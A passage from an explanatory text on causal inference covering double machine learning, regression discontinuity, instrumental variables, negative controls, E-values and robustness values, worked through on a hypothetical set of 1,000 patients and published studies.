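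Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, offer a way around this. In the simplest version, they assume that

outcome = θ × treatment + g(confounders) + noise

treatment = m(confounders) + noise

where θ is the causal effect and the functions g and m can have almost any shape. The method then works as follows.

1. Split the data at random into several parts, such as five.
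2. Set one part aside. On the rest, train one model to predict the treatment from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from the confounders.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside, and subtract the predictions from the actual values. The differences are called residuals.
4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is an estimate of θ.
5. Do the same for each of the other parts, and average the slopes.

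For the 1,000 patients, the best prediction of treatment is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. The best prediction of death from severity alone is 0.32 for severe cases (160 of 500 died) and 0.09 for mild ones (45 of 500). Overfitting is not a concern with only two large groups to average, so this example omits the splitting.

| | Patients | Treatment residual | Average outcome residual |
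|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 |

To get the slope, multiply the two residuals for each patient, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared treatment residuals:

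slope = −12 / 160 = −0.075

This equals the adjusted difference. The estimate relies most on patients whose treatment was unexpected given their severity, namely untreated severe cases and treated mild ones.

Predicting the treatment as well as the outcome makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the predictions. Suppose regularization shrinks the predicted death rates to 30 and 11 percent instead of 32 and 9. If the treatment probabilities are correct, the slope is still exactly −0.075, because the treatment residuals average zero at each level of severity and the error cancels. If the treatment probabilities are wrong too, say 0.75 and 0.25, the slope is −0.068. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the bias from regularization depends on the product of the two errors, so it can be negligible even if neither model is very accurate.

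Splitting the data solves a different problem. A model flexible enough to memorize its training patients would predict their outcomes perfectly, so the outcome residuals and the estimated effect would both be zero. The analyst therefore calculates residuals only for patients the model was not trained on, since it can't have memorized them. Each part of the data is set aside in turn, so all of the data are used in the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this cross-fitting.

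For a treatment that people either get or don't, analysts often use a version that doesn't assume the same effect for everyone. For each patient, they take the predicted outcome with treatment minus the predicted outcome without it. They then calculate the prediction error, which is the patient's actual outcome minus the outcome predicted for the option the patient actually had, and multiply it by the patient's weight from the weighting method. They add the result if the patient was treated and subtract it if not. The estimate is the average over all patients, and it would be −7.5 points even in the case where regression gave −8.7.

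Ahrens and colleagues tested this version in a simulation based on 9,915 real American households. They estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan adds to a household's financial assets. The true effect in the simulation was about $6,889. Every method used random forests for its predictions.

| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | $47 | 94.5% |
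| The same formula without splitting the data | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome predictions only | $595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting only | $756 | 85.1% |

The last two methods did badly even though their intervals used the true spread of the estimates, which no analyst with real data would know. However, the simulation guaranteed that the recorded variables included every confounder. Ahrens and colleagues stress that double machine learning is useful only after someone has defined the quantity to estimate and justified the assumptions that connect it to the data.

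### Choosing the prediction method

The theory allows any prediction method that is accurate enough, but in practice the choice of method can determine the estimated effect. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, reviewed 36 published applications and found that 27 had tried only one algorithm. The lasso and random forests were the most common choices. Fuhr and colleagues then ran tests on simulated data with 1,000 observations and five confounders, varying the shape of the confounders' influence on the treatment and the outcome.

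| Shape of the confounding | Linear regression or lasso | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Accurate | Accurate | Very slightly biased |
| U-shaped | No better than no adjustment | Most accurate | Close to unbiased |
| Pairs of confounders that interact | No better than no adjustment | Heavily biased | Small bias |
| Steps | Removed part of the bias | Removed more of it | Most accurate |

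Linear adjustment fails when confounding is U-shaped. Suppose doctors treat the youngest and oldest patients most often, and these patients are also the most likely to die. The best straight line through a symmetrical U is flat, so a linear model predicts the same treatment and the same risk at every age, and subtracting those predictions removes none of the confounding. The lasso, although a machine-learning method, can fit a curve only if the analyst adds a term for it, such as the square of age. An additive model fits the U without such a term. The analyst can also plot from this model how age affects treatment and how it affects the outcome, and ask a doctor whether both curves make sense.

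The flexible methods were reasonably accurate with up to five confounders, but their errors grew when there were 20 or more. Variables that affected only the outcome made the estimates more precise, but variables that affected only the treatment made them worse, because they left less unexplained variation in the treatment for estimating its effect.

When Fuhr and colleagues added a confounder that was missing from the data, every method was biased. The flexible methods were somewhat less biased because they still removed the measured confounding. When the recorded variables were colliders instead of confounders, the only unbiased method was a plain regression of the outcome on the treatment, with no adjustment, and the methods that had adjusted best for confounders were the most biased.

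An analyst can compare prediction methods by how well they predict cases they were not trained on. In simulations by Fuhr and colleagues, methods that predicted both the treatment and the outcome more accurately also gave better estimates of the effect. But as the case of colliders shows, this holds only if the analyst adjusts for the right variables.

Ahrens and colleagues give a case where this check matters. Using 258,352 job postings on MTurk, Amazon's online labour market, they estimated how much sooner a task finds a worker if it pays more. They tried 12 prediction methods, and the estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1, where −1 would mean that 1 percent more pay shortens the wait by about 1 percent. The two extremes came from neural networks that explained less than 2 percent of the variation in waiting times, so an analyst who had tried only one of those networks could easily have published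 a badly wrong number. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85 percent of the variation and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06.

The random split can also affect the estimate, especially in small datasets. Fuhr and colleagues reanalyzed the data on 506 Boston areas that Zhao and Hastie had used to study air pollution and house prices. Repeated runs of the same method gave noticeably different results, so Fuhr and colleagues ran it 199 times and reported the median. At the average pollution level, one more unit of nitrogen oxides lowered prices by an estimated 7.7 to 9.6 percent with the flexible methods and 7.1 percent with the original 1978 regression. All of these estimates hold the share of poorer residents fixed, so they may omit the same part of the effect as Zhao and Hastie's plots, and a better algorithm would not recover it.

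### Estimates that a person can read

Double machine learning produces a single number that is easy to read, but the adjustment behind it may come from two black-box models. A reader who wants to check the adjustment has several alternatives.

The simplest method is to match on a few important confounders and print the matched groups. A doctor could then compare a treated patient with the matched untreated patients, and might notice that one of them went untreated because he was already dying, which no summary statistic would have revealed. The method works only if there are few enough confounders for close matches to exist.

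It can also help to show which confounders matter most. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the confounding bias among the confounders, according to how much adding each one to the adjustment set changes the bias. The confounding bias is the unadjusted difference between treated and untreated people minus the fully adjusted effect. For the 1,000 patients this is 9 − (−7.5) = 16.5 points, all of which goes to severity because it is the only confounder. With several confounders, a reader could see which ones contribute most to the correction and check how well the hospital measured them. But the calculation assumes that the full set of recorded variables is a valid adjustment set, so it can't reveal a missing confounder. A confounder may also get a share of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel out.

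A decision tree can show how the effect differs between groups. An ordinary tree chooses its splits to predict the outcome, whereas an effect tree looks for splits that separate people who benefit a lot from people who benefit little. For the 1,000 patients it could have two leaves:

- severe illness: treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 points
- mild illness: treatment lowers the risk of death by 5 points

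A hospital could act on such a tree, for instance by giving priority to severe cases when the treatment is scarce. But an algorithm that searches many possible splits will find some large differences by chance. A good procedure therefore uses one set of patients to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects.

Even then, differences in effect between groups are much harder to estimate than the average effect. In this table, the 95 percent interval for the average reduction runs from about 1.6 to 13.4 points, so the treatment probably helps. The interval for the difference between severe and mild cases runs from about −7 to 17 points. The data from these 1,000 patients don't show that severe cases benefit more, even though the tree makes it look that way. A split on severity also would not establish that severity itself changes how well the treatment works, because severe cases may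 differ from mild ones in other ways, such as age.

### Additive models that follow a causal graph

Zapata Gonzalez makes the whole causal model readable by fitting a separate additive model for each variable, using only its direct causes in the graph. In the simulated factory from the first section, the model of energy use contains only batch size and productivity, and other models predict productivity and the number of workers. To answer a question such as do(size = 300), the analyst sets the size of every batch to 300, predicts the variables that depend directly on size, and uses those predictions as inputs to the next models in the graph, ending with energy use.

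The table gives the average absolute error in units of energy, on 8,000 new batches and on 8,000 batches under the intervention.

| Model | New batches | do(size = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, all variables | 259 | 16,522 |
| Additive models along the graph | 173 | 656 |
| Linear regression, all variables | 872 | 67,071 |
| Linear regressions along the graph | 11,134 | 10,012 |
| Random forest, all variables | 9,151 | 14,013 |
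| Random forests along the graph | 8,947 | 1,097 |

The additive model with all variables had an error 64 times larger under the intervention, partly because it put misplaced weight on the number of workers and partly because of how the comparison worked. For the ordinary models, Zapata Gonzalez changed the size of each batch to 300 and left the other entries alone, so each batch kept the number of workers that had suited its old size. Such combinations would have been rare in the training data, so the models had to extrapolate.

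The linear regressions show that test accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under an intervention. When fitted along the graph, they had 43 times the error of the ordinary additive model on new batches, because straight lines fit this factory's data badly. Yet under the intervention they did better than all six ordinary models that Zapata Gonzalez tried.

The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark datasets from other researchers, each with 4 to 9 variables. After rescaling, the additive models had a median error on new cases of 0.190 with all variables and 0.195 when they followed the graph. Under interventions, the median error was 1.12 with all variables and 1.05 when they followed the graph. Every other method also did better under interventions when it followed the graph. But none of the models predicted the effects of interventions well, and predicting zero for every rescaled value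 would have given a smaller total error.

The models received the correct graph on the benchmark datasets too, so the study didn't test what happens when the graph is wrong. If someone had drawn an arrow from workers to energy, the additive model of energy would again have included the number of workers, and its curve would have looked just as clear.

### Comparing the estimates with experiments

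Simulations can show that a method works when its assumptions hold. To test whether those assumptions hold in practice, researchers take a randomized experiment, set aside its control group, and try to recover the experimental result from observational data.

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde checked regression estimates against an experiment on the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training and work experience to people with very poor job prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024) retell the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. In the experiment, the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the regression methods of the time. Many of the estimates were large and negative, as if the training had lowered earnings, and they varied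 widely between models. Tests of how well the models fitted the data did little to identify the ones that agreed with the experiment.

The survey groups were a poor comparison. The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Only 17 percent of the trainees were married, compared with 71 and 87 percent in the surveys. A regression that uses the survey men to estimate what the trainees would have earned without the programme has to extrapolate a long way.

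In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They restricted the data to men whose 1974 earnings were also known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They then used propensity scores to select the survey members who resembled the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental one.

Imbens and Xu find that both sides were partly right. When they keep only comparable people, a range of modern methods give similar estimates. But as a placebo test, they also estimate the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training. The true effect must be zero, but the estimates generally are not. The trainees and the survey members must therefore still differ in ways that the recorded variables don't capture. An analyst with no experiment to compare against could easily take agreement among the methods as confirmation, even if they all shared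 the same bias.

Today's data are far richer, but that has not always been enough. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7 million users each. In each experiment, Facebook had randomly chosen some users not to see the ad. The researchers ignored those users and compared people who had seen the ad with people who could have seen it but happened not to. They adjusted for over 5,000 features, including age, interests, past activity and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. They used both double machine learning and a method that groups users by propensity score, with deep neural networks making the predictions that each method needs.

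The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased the share of exposed users who took some action. The last column shows the median absolute difference between the lifts from double machine learning and from the experiment.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score groups | Error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
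| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

In roughly four fifths of the comparisons, adjustment with double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw difference between exposed and unexposed users did. But it still typically made ads look several times as effective as they were.

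Gordon and colleagues think this is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" Whether someone sees an ad depends on whether they go online during the campaign and on an automatic auction among advertisers each time they do. People who spend more time online are also more likely to buy things online. The auction uses constantly updated information that Facebook doesn't store, because there are billions of auctions a day. So some of the variables that decided who saw the ad were missing from the data, despite the 5,000 features.

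This suggests why observational estimates do better in some fields than in others. An important factor is whether the records contain the reasons for treatment. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a laboratory result usually leaves that result in the patient's file, and an analyst can adjust for it. The auction left no such record, and the surveys in LaLonde's study did not record why a man would have joined the programme. The comparison group also matters. Two groups of patients who start different drugs for the same illness are likely to be more alike than trainees and a national sample of employed men. Even with good records, a badly designed comparison can still mislead, as the studies of women who were already taking hormones showed.

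Confounding that remains after adjustment also matters more when the effect is small. In the median Facebook comparison for final steps such as purchases, the ad led about 2 more people in every 10,000 exposed users to act. Suppose, using invented baselines, that 40 in 10,000 exposed users would have bought the product without the ad, while only 34 in 10,000 unexposed users buy it because they are online less. The ad raises the 40 to 42. Even if adjustment removes two thirds of the baseline gap of 6, the remaining 2 doubles the ad's estimated effect. Confounding of 2 in 10,000 would hardly matter for a treatment that lowers the risk of death from 25 to 17.5 percent.

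## Dealing with confounders that were not measured

No adjustment method can correct for a confounder that nobody recorded, such as the auctions that decided who saw an ad on Facebook. The analyst can instead look for variation in the feature that the confounder did not produce, for example because a lottery, a guideline cut-off or the duty roster decided who got a treatment. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the confounded comparison and work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

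The 1,000 patients from the last two sections are a good test case because we know the treatment's true effect. Half were severely ill, and doctors mostly treated the severe cases. Treating everyone rather than no one would have lowered the death rate from 25 to 17.5 percent. Now suppose nobody recorded severity. The analyst sees only that 25 percent of treated patients died, compared with 16 percent of untreated patients.

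### Random assignment

If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, severity cannot influence the decision. About half of each group will be severe cases, so we should expect 17.5 percent of treated patients and 25 percent of untreated patients to die. The simple comparison is then right even if nobody recorded severity or thought of it. The same goes for frailty and every other cause of death. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but a confidence interval allows for these differences, and they shrink as the trial grows.

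Whether random assignment deals with unmeasured confounders depends on how the trial was run. If patients who feel worse drop out of one group more often, the remaining patients are no longer comparable. If some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned, comparing the assigned groups gives the effect of being assigned the treatment rather than of taking it.

A trial also does not establish what would happen in other populations. The 7.5-point benefit is an average of 10 points for severe cases and 5 for mild ones. In a hospital where only 10 percent of patients are severe, the benefit would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 points. An analyst can make this correction only if both hospitals recorded severity. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) covers cases where such a variable is hidden. A hidden variable matters only if it differs between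 the trial and the new population and also changes how well the treatment works. The paper multiplies measures of these two associations and calculates how large the product would have to be to overturn the result. The analyst can then compute the same product for each recorded variable, treating it as if it had been hidden. If all of these products are too small to overturn the result, a hidden variable would need a larger product than any recorded one to do so.

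A trial also does not show the effect of versions of the treatment that it did not test. A discount sent by email, for example, may work differently from one that a salesperson offers after a complaint.

A small experiment can test one term of a readable model. In the software company's regression, each unit of discount appeared to lower the chance of renewal by 3 points, although the true effect was +2. The company could take 2,000 customers whose contracts are about to end and give a random half of them one extra unit of discount. If about 80 percent of customers renew, the 95 percent interval will extend about 3.5 points on each side of the estimate. An estimate of +2 would therefore have an interval from −1.5 to +5.5, which excludes −3. The company would then know that the term in its model is not the effect of a discount, but it still wouldn't know whether discounts help. For the interval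 around an estimate of +2 to exclude zero, it would need about 3,100 customers in each group.

A mismatch between the experiment and the model can arise from confounding or because the model holds a mediator fixed, as with the logins in the training example.

### Jumps in shape functions

Regression discontinuity is a method for cases where a rule assigns treatment by a cutoff, so that among people close to the cutoff, treatment is assigned almost at random. Suppose British family doctors prescribe statins to every patient with a cardiovascular risk score above 20 percent and to nobody below it. Patients who score 19.9 and 20.1 are nearly alike, but only those who score 20.1 get the drug. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* (2014) uses this example to explain that a jump in cholesterol at 20 percent is then the average effect of statins for patients at the threshold.

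Shape functions can reveal such rules to someone who didn't know about them. In the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues noticed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Pneumonia is unlikely to become suddenly more dangerous at a particular birthday, so a jump suggests that people start doing something differently. For example, doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realizing it. But the error bars are wide at 86, so that jump may not be real. They are narrower around 67, but even a real jump there would not isolate the effect of any one factor, because retirement can change people's activity, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor.

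Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched for such patterns systematically. They replaced each step in a curve with a straight slope and measured how much worse the model then fitted the recorded deaths. In the pneumonia data, risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. They also compared three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, spanning about three decades. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out in the newer records. Human biology hardly changes in that time, so this suggests that the jumps came from medical practice.

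In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, a threshold that doctors follow strictly can produce a jump, while one they follow loosely can produce a hump. The newest records, covering 76,540 hospital stays, show a hump for creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, with risk highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that. Use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The researchers infer that dialysis protects the sickest patients and that wider use could help patients with less creatinine.

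The first inference is plausible because the treatment changes in roughly the right places. The second is more doubtful. People on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, so the curve may fall partly because the patients at high levels are of a different kind. Even if dialysis explains the fall, dialysis may help less at a creatinine level of 4 than at 6. Lengerich and colleagues say that firm causal conclusions would require prospective studies.

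An analyst who wants to turn a jump in a model's curve into an estimate should first check that the jump is real. In models built from trees, every curve is a series of steps, and a step based on only a few patients can go up in one model and down in another. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) examined a curve that showed a sudden dip in risk at certain values of a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Of 10,000 additive models that all predicted well, 7,012 had the dip, but in some of the others the curve jumped up at the same place. Only about one patient in 8,000 had a value in that range.

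The next check is whether the treatment changes at exactly the same value. Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024), in *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, reanalysed data from an HIV programme. Under the national guidelines, patients with fewer than 350 CD4 immune cells per microlitre of blood could start therapy at once, while the others had to wait. When patients don't all follow the rule, the effect is

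effect at the cut-off = jump in the outcome / jump in the share treated

Kowalska and colleagues found that doctors had probably used a cut-off of 355, not 350. At 355, the share of patients who had to wait jumped by about 28 percentage points. Waiting lowered the chance of staying in care by about 56 points (95 percent interval 38 to 85) among patients for whom the cut-off decided when they started. When they applied the standard method at 350 to patients with counts between 200 and 500, the share who had to wait rose by only 9 points, and the interval included zero. A five-cell error in the cut-off therefore made the method unreliable.

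A comparison at a cut-off is also less reliable if someone can move people across it. *Causal evidence that herpes zoster vaccination prevents a proportion of dementia cases* uses a shingles vaccination programme in which eligibility depended on date of birth, with a cut-off of 2 September 1933. The people giving the vaccine couldn't change a patient's recorded date of birth, and a test found no bunching of patients on one side of the date. A blood pressure cut-off is less secure, because staff may round a reading to 80 or measure again when a patient is close to it.

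Finally, the analyst should check that characteristics fixed before treatment, such as sex and earlier illnesses, don't also jump at the cut-off. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* compares this to the balance checks in a randomized trial. But the analyst can't check characteristics that weren't recorded. The analyst must also assume, without being able to test it, that average outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cut-off without the rule.

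If these checks succeed, the analyst should estimate the effect from the outcomes of people near the cut-off instead of taking it from the shape function, which holds all the other features fixed, including some that may result from the treatment. The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, but it can be accurate. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* applied the method to statins in routine health records and got results similar to those of randomized trials.

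### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable also moves some people into treatment for reasons unrelated to the confounders, but it doesn't need a cut-off. Suppose two teams take turns on duty at the hospital, and patients arrive without regard to which team is working. Each team sees 500 of the 1,000 patients, and half of each team's patients are severe cases. Team A is more inclined to give the treatment.

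| | Team A | Team B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Died | 19.75% | 21.25% | −1.5 points |

The ratio formula is

effect = difference in the outcome / difference in the share treated

which here is −1.5 / 20 = −0.075. This is the correct 7.5-point reduction, and the analyst got it without knowing anyone's severity. (I chose numbers that add up to the original table: team A treats 90 percent of severe cases and 30 percent of mild ones, and team B treats 70 and 10 percent.) The division is necessary because the team on duty made a difference to the treatment of only one patient in five.

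The result applies to the patients whose treatment depended on the roster. Half of them were severe cases, so the result is the average of the 10-point and 5-point effects. If the teams had disagreed only about mild cases, the ratio would have been −5 points. The formula also assumes that team A would treat every patient whom team B would treat.

The main untestable assumption is that the team affects deaths only through this treatment. Suppose team A is also better at preventing infections, which lowers its death rate by another 0.5 points. The difference in death rates becomes −2 points, and the estimate becomes −10 instead of −7.5. The ratio multiplies the error by five because the teams' treatment rates differ by only 20 percentage points. If they differed by 5 points, it would multiply the error by 20.

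Chance errors grow in the same way. With 1,000 patients, the 95 percent interval would run from about −32 to +18 points, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 25,000 patients.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2021), in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, describe how the economist David Card studied the effect of schooling on earnings. He used growing up near a college as an instrument, because students who live far away face higher costs. The resulting estimate is that an extra year of education raises earnings by 13.2 percent. This assumes that, after adjustment for the recorded background variables, living near a college is connected with earnings only through schooling. That assumption may not hold, since places with colleges may also have better schools or better-paid jobs.

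The ratio is the same as in regression discontinuity, but Kowalska and colleagues point out that the assumptions are very different. A patient's CD4 count affects health directly, so it would be a bad instrument. Regression discontinuity can still use it, because its direct effect should be almost the same at a count of 354 as at 356.

### Invariance across settings

Differences between hospitals, regions or periods can also help. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method that assumes an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every setting, even if those causes are more common in some settings than others.

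Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but treats half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. There, 17.5 percent of treated patients and 25 percent of untreated ones die. A model fitted at the first hospital using only treatment predicts 25 and 16 percent, so its predictions are wrong at the second. A model that also uses severity would predict the death rates correctly at both.

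The method tries every combination of recorded features and tests whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in every setting. It then lists only the features that belong to every combination that passes. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 95 percent chance that everything on the list is a direct cause. In this example, with severity unrecorded and enough patients, no combination would pass. The analyst would get no estimate but would learn that something was missing. The list can also be empty because two features are near copies of each other. A combination with either one may then pass, so neither belongs to every passing combination.

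We must assume, but cannot test, that the settings differ only in ways that don't change how the outcome depends on its direct causes. If the second hospital also has better nurses, even the model with treatment and severity will fail. As with the standing desks, the settings must also differ in a way that would make the misleading model fail.

### Negative controls

Many datasets have no lottery, cut-off, instrument or useful second setting. An analyst can still look for signs of hidden confounding with a negative control, a comparison where the true effect should be zero but the suspected confounder would produce an association.

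Suppose the hospital recorded who arrived by ambulance, and that 70 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones did. Then 60 percent of treated patients came by ambulance (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20), compared with 30 percent of untreated ones. The treatment began after they arrived, so it cannot have caused this gap. The groups must have differed beforehand, which makes the higher death rate among treated patients suspect. The previous section's test on earnings before the training programme worked in the same way.

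The control can also be a different exposure. In a study of whether smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight, researchers might also look at the father's smoking. It should have a much smaller biological effect than the mother's, but it is related to many of the same social conditions. If the father's and mother's smoking were equally strongly associated with lower birth weight, confounding would be a likely explanation.

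A negative control assumes that the treatment has no effect on the control outcome and that the important confounders affect it. The second assumption is easy to overlook when the result is reassuring. Comparing eye colour instead of ambulance arrivals would have shown no gap, but only because eye colour is unrelated to severity.

### The E-value

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe the confounder with two numbers. One is how many times as common it is in one treatment group as in the other, and the other is how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. If these are a and b, then confounding can change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

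B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the value that a and b would both need for B to equal the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting a = b = E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

The risk ratio among the 1,000 patients is 25/16 = 1.56, so the E-value is 1.56 + √(1.56 × 0.56) = 2.5. A hidden confounder could explain away the apparent harm if it were 2.5 times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by 2.5. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger, so a confounder that only doubled the risk of death would have to be about 3.6 times as common among the treated.

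Severity easily exceeds this. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients (80 percent against 20), and it multiplies the risk of death by four in untreated patients and six in treated ones. Using the larger figure, B = 4 × 6 / (4 + 6 − 1) = 2.67, so severity could bring the risk ratio down to as little as 1.56 / 2.67 = 0.59. The true ratio is 17.5/25 = 0.70. An analyst without the severity data could not have calculated the true ratio. But a doctor could have said that a fourfold difference in severity was quite possible, which would have been enough reason not to call the treatment harmful.

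VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For the 1,000 patients, that end is 1.21 and its E-value is 1.7. They give these examples from research on breastfeeding:

| Outcome and comparison | Ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant death from respiratory infection, formula only against breastfeeding only | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
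| Ovarian cancer, mothers who breastfed for 6–12 months against mothers who did not | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Childhood leukaemia, breastfed against not breastfed | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The p-value was below 0.001 for leukaemia and 0.006 for ovarian cancer, so the association with leukaemia is less likely to be due to chance. But it would take a weaker unmeasured confounder to explain the association with leukaemia than to explain the one with ovarian cancer.

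### Criticisms of E-values

The E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio, so it contains no new information about the study, and an E-value of 2.5 is neither large nor small in itself. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies with the same E-value, one of which adjusted for income, education, occupation and wealth, and the other only for whether people went to college. The first result is more secure, because a hidden confounder would need the same strength over and above all four variables. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) say they deliberately gave no cut-offs, and recommend comparing the E-value with the associations of the measured variables, or with earlier studies that did measure the missing confounder.

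Critics also worry that researchers use E-values to dismiss confounding. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 articles that reported E-values. According to VanderWeele and Mathur's summary, only 34 named a specific confounder that might be unmeasured, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. Researchers may also leave out unfavorable E-values. VanderWeele and Mathur accept these points but say journals should require some form of sensitivity analysis. They add that 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all, so dropping E-values would hardly solve the problem.

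Several hidden confounders can together be much stronger than any one of them. VanderWeele and Mathur concede this too, and say that data missing three or four important known confounders are probably unsuitable for the question. Confounding cannot explain away the estimate if its associations with the exposure and the outcome are both weaker than the E-value. But the E-value describes a worst case, so even confounding of that strength may not explain away the estimate, especially if the confounder is rare.

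The E-value calculation covers only confounding. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that the same formula can be used with a hazard ratio when the outcome is rare. By this formula, the hazard ratio of 0.89 for current smokers in the OpenSAFELY study of COVID-19 deaths has an E-value of 1.5. But much of the concern about that hazard ratio was that the model adjusted for respiratory disease, and the E-value does not measure the bias this can cause. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists handling several kinds of bias at once as an open problem.

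### The robustness value

For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden confounder by the share of variation it explains. One share is of the variation in treatment that the recorded variables leave unexplained. The other is of the variation in the outcome that the recorded variables and the treatment leave unexplained. The robustness value is the size that both shares would need for the confounder to bring the estimate to zero:

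RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, so a reader can calculate the robustness value from an ordinary regression table. For the 1,000 patients, a regression of death on treatment alone gives a coefficient of 9 points and a standard error of 2.54. So t = 3.54, f = 3.54 / √998 = 0.112, and the robustness value is 10.6 percent.

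Severity explains 36 percent of the variation in treatment but only 7.5 percent of the remaining variation in deaths. The second figure is below 10.6 percent, yet severity still reverses the result. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains, a confounder can fall short of the robustness value on one side if it makes up for this on the other. Cinelli and Hazlett's formula gives the exact bias:

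bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom × 0.075 × 0.36 / (1 − 0.36)) = 16.5 points

Subtracting 16.5 from 9 gives the true −7.5. More patients from the same hospital would not make the result more robust, because t grows with the square root of the sample size and f stays the same.

The difficult part is judging whether such a confounder is likely to exist. Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a survey about violence in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable to peace. Within a village, the attackers knew almost nothing about individuals except their gender, and they targeted women for sexual violence. A researcher can therefore argue that no hidden variable explains more of who was harmed than gender does, and calculate how much of the estimate would remain if a confounder were as strong as gender. This argument depends on knowledge of the attacks.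 Cinelli and Hazlett also warn against the common shortcut of comparing a hidden confounder with a measured variable's ordinary regression statistics, because leaving out the confounder can distort those statistics too.

Estimates from instrumental variables need the same scrutiny. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) reanalysed a study of protest and calculated a version of the robustness value of 0.331 for adjustment with the recorded variables and 0.017 for an instrumental variable. In that study, a far smaller violation of the assumptions could have undermined the instrumental variable estimate than the adjusted estimate.

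## Wording and judging a causal claim

An analyst's evidence may range from a single coefficient to a randomized trial. Most readers will see only a sentence or a chart, and experiments show that they often infer more from it than it supports.

### How people read explanations

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. For each of nine features, including having an advanced degree, getting expensive haircuts and owning an office plant, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that feature to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The study used this second rating to measure causal belief.

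A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

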